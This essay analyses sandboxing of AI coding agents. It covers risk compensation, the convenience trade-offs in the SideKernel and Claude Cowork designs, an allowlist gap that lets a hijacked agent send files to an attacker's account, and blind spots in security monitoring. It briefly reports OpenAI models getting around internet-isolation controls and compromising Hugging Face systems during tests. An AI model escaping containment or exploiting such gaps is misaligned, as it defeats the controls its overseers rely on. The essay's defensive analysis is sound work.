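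Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, but it didn't compare sandboxed sessions with others, so sandboxes may not be the cause. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may therefore be intervening less partly because agents need less supervision, in which case the chance of harm per action could also be falling.

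People can also become more careful. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes a developer who took away an agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made unwanted changes.

#### Evidence from cars, helmets and masks

Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to a safety measure. The idea is often traced to the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied American car safety standards, such as those for seat belts. He reasoned that people in safer cars would drive more intensively, and concluded that the standards had no overall effect. According to *Give PrEP a chance*, a paper on HIV prevention, later work showed his results were wrong.

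Later studies of other safety measures mostly suggest that the effect is small or absent. A systematic review covered 23 studies of whether bicycle helmets lead to riskier behaviour. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory.

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016), people wore an eye tracker attached to either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those wearing the helmet scored higher on laboratory tests of risk taking, even though it offered no protection in the experiment. This doesn't show that helmets make people cycle more dangerously. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, people stood closer to someone in a mask, but this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

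A partial response would leave a sandbox with some safety benefit, as in the third row of the table. But developers may compensate more than cyclists do. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review by Hedlund that identified four factors affecting risk compensation:

- how visible the safety measure is
- how much people think it protects them
- whether they have a reason to change their behaviour
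- how much control they have over the situation

All four are likely to be high for a developer who installs a sandbox in order to run an agent unattended. Vendors openly promote sandboxes as a way to supervise agents less, whereas few people buy a helmet to cycle faster. A developer who gets a sandbox by default and hardly notices it has less reason to change their behavior.

### Which limits designers loosen

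Convenience also affects which protections end up in a sandbox. Prasakis designed SideKernel around the difficulties that people reported in the survey, and decided to apply the usual rule of denying everything by default only selectively. Prasakis lists two risks accepted in return:

- The agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder, because SideKernel shares the folder automatically.
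- A malicious agent could expose a harmful service to the developer's Mac, because SideKernel automatically forwards every port the agent opens.

Prasakis defends the shared folder by arguing that developers expect it, since an agent running directly on the Mac has the same access. The argument is reasonable, because an agent that couldn't change the project would be of little use for programming. Automatic port forwarding is more a matter of convenience, because a sandbox could require the developer's approval before opening each port.

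SideKernel has 8 of the 9 planned features that concern the developer's own Mac, but only 1 of the 3 that concern outside connections, where other people's data is most at risk. That one is a switch that blocks every connection except those to Claude's own service. Prasakis has postponed an allowlist, a record of the addresses an agent contacts, and a record of what the agent does inside the sandbox.

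Many survey respondents had asked for more detailed security policies and better records of agents' activity, but Prasakis built SideKernel for the three most common groups of difficulties. It was a student project with a deadline, so the absence of those features doesn't prove that Prasakis considered them unimportant.

Convenience was sometimes compatible with security. SideKernel protects the Claude login by keeping it outside the sandbox, and the developer can use that login inside and out without signing in twice.

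#### Claude Cowork's redesign

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. Its users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic originally put the whole agent inside a virtual machine. This included the agent loop, the part of the harness that sends requests to the model and handles its tool calls. Nothing outside the virtual machine was authorized to lift the limits on the agent.

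Cowork's agent loop used to run inside a virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the user's computer so that Claude could still respond and help fix the problem, but kept the code that the agent runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the change had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach.

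The reply is convincing about mistaken commands, which can still damage only what the virtual machine can reach, but it is less complete about attacks. In the first design, no outside program had the power to grant exceptions. Anthropic had presented this as a strength, but it doesn't explain how far the new design preserves it.

Anthropic also moved Cowork's local MCP servers, which are helper programs, out of the virtual machine because they were harder to audit there, updates could break them, and some needed to work with other programs on the computer. Users now have to trust these servers as they would any other software they install, though a company's administrators can decide which ones to allow.

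Although Anthropic loosened some of Cowork's limits for reliability, it kept the virtual machine, which took a lot of engineering work. It also lets users share a folder in a mode where the agent can edit files but can't delete them, which is stricter than SideKernel's shared folder.

### Protections that save little time

Prasakis's choices and Cowork's redesign suggest that protections are most at risk when they bring the user no convenience. Three matter particularly for leaks and attacks:

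| Protection | Safety benefit | Usual effect on the developer's time |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow allowlist | Fewer places where data can go | Lost time when a needed address is missing |
| Restricted credentials | Less damage to databases and other outside systems | Lost time when a task needs more access |
| Monitoring by a security team | Problems come to light sooner | Little or none |

**Narrow allowlists.** An allowlist usually checks which service a connection goes to, but not which account on that service receives the data. Someone outside Anthropic reported this problem in Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's own service to work. A hijacked agent could send a user's files to an attacker's account there, and the allowlist would allow it because the destination is approved.

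Anthropic fixed this by checking that each request belongs to the user's own session. It now assumes that approving an address permits the use of everything available there. Developers would never have noticed the difference in their daily work, so a vendor that listened only to complaints about convenience would have had no reason to fix the problem.

Cowork keeps the user's main credentials outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a narrower credential for each session. A thief could do less with this credential because it allows less access and Anthropic can cancel it without affecting the user's own. Restricted credentials can sometimes improve productivity too. Anthropic points out that companies can use an agent with read-only database access much more widely than one that can change live data.

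Many companies run security software on every employee's computer to detect suspicious programs and files. When Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, that software detects only a single process and can't inspect what runs inside it, so the isolation that contains the agent also hides its activity from the company's security team. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but acknowledges that these don't replace live monitoring. An attack could do more damage if the team takes longer to notice it.

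Developers say they want some of these protections. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% wanted lasting records or audit logs and 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can access. But almost none of the settings files that UpGuard examined forbade anything. People may want detailed controls but be unwilling to take the time to configure them.

A sandbox can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during internal security tests in July 2026, OpenAI models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Restricted credentials and monitoring are especially valuable after such a failure because they may still limit the damage.

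### A loose sandbox for many people or a strict one for a few

Despite these weaknesses, an imperfect sandbox may prevent more harm than a strict one if far more people use it. Suppose 100 developers each have an expected harm of 20 hours a year. Five would accept a strict sandbox that prevents 90% of the damage, while 60 would accept a loose one that prevents 50%. The strict sandbox's users don't change how they work, but the loose one's users might:

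| Sandbox | Change in each user's agent actions | Total harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, 5 users | None | 90 hours |
| Loose, 60 users | None | 600 hours |
| Loose, 60 users | 50% more | 300 hours |
| Loose, 60 users | Twice as many | 0 hours |
| Loose, 60 users | Three times as many | −600 hours |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the argument depends on risk compensation. The loose sandbox prevents more harm as long as its users' actions increase by less than 85%. Evidence from helmets and masks suggests a modest increase, while the way vendors promote sandboxes suggests a larger one. Many developers already leave agents unattended without a sandbox, so they have less room to increase their risk, which favours the loose sandbox.

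For ordinary accidents, such as deleting a folder outside the project, wide use of a loose sandbox is therefore probably better than limited use of a strict one. But a loose sandbox with an open network may do almost nothing to stop an agent from sending data out, so adding more users wouldn't do much to prevent leaks. A developer who handles customer records or publishes a popular software library may need the stricter version even if most colleagues don't.

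*Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, an experiment on security decisions, supports matching protection to risk. Its data suggest that pushing the same security measure on everyone can waste more than it saves, while adoption by people with higher risks or lower costs can bring a net benefit. Anthropic similarly recommends matching the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise the agent. It considers both too much friction for experts and too much trust in people who can't judge an agent's commands to be failures.

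Companies can require containment instead of leaving the choice to each developer. Anthropic's guidance explains how an organisation can require Claude Code's built-in sandbox and stop employees from loosening its limits. Claude Code can't enforce the use of a container or virtual machine itself, so a company that wants one has to block other installations with its own device-management software.

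*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators require some agent products to show users that a sandbox is on and whether it is still working. Information about its condition could include the sandbox's age and any sign that activity has leaked out. Many products already show that an agent is in a sandbox, but not the sandbox's condition. According to the paper, nobody yet knows which measurements to use, and bad ones could make a broken sandbox look healthy. Risk compensation would make that mistake worse, because people who trusted the display might supervise the agent even less.
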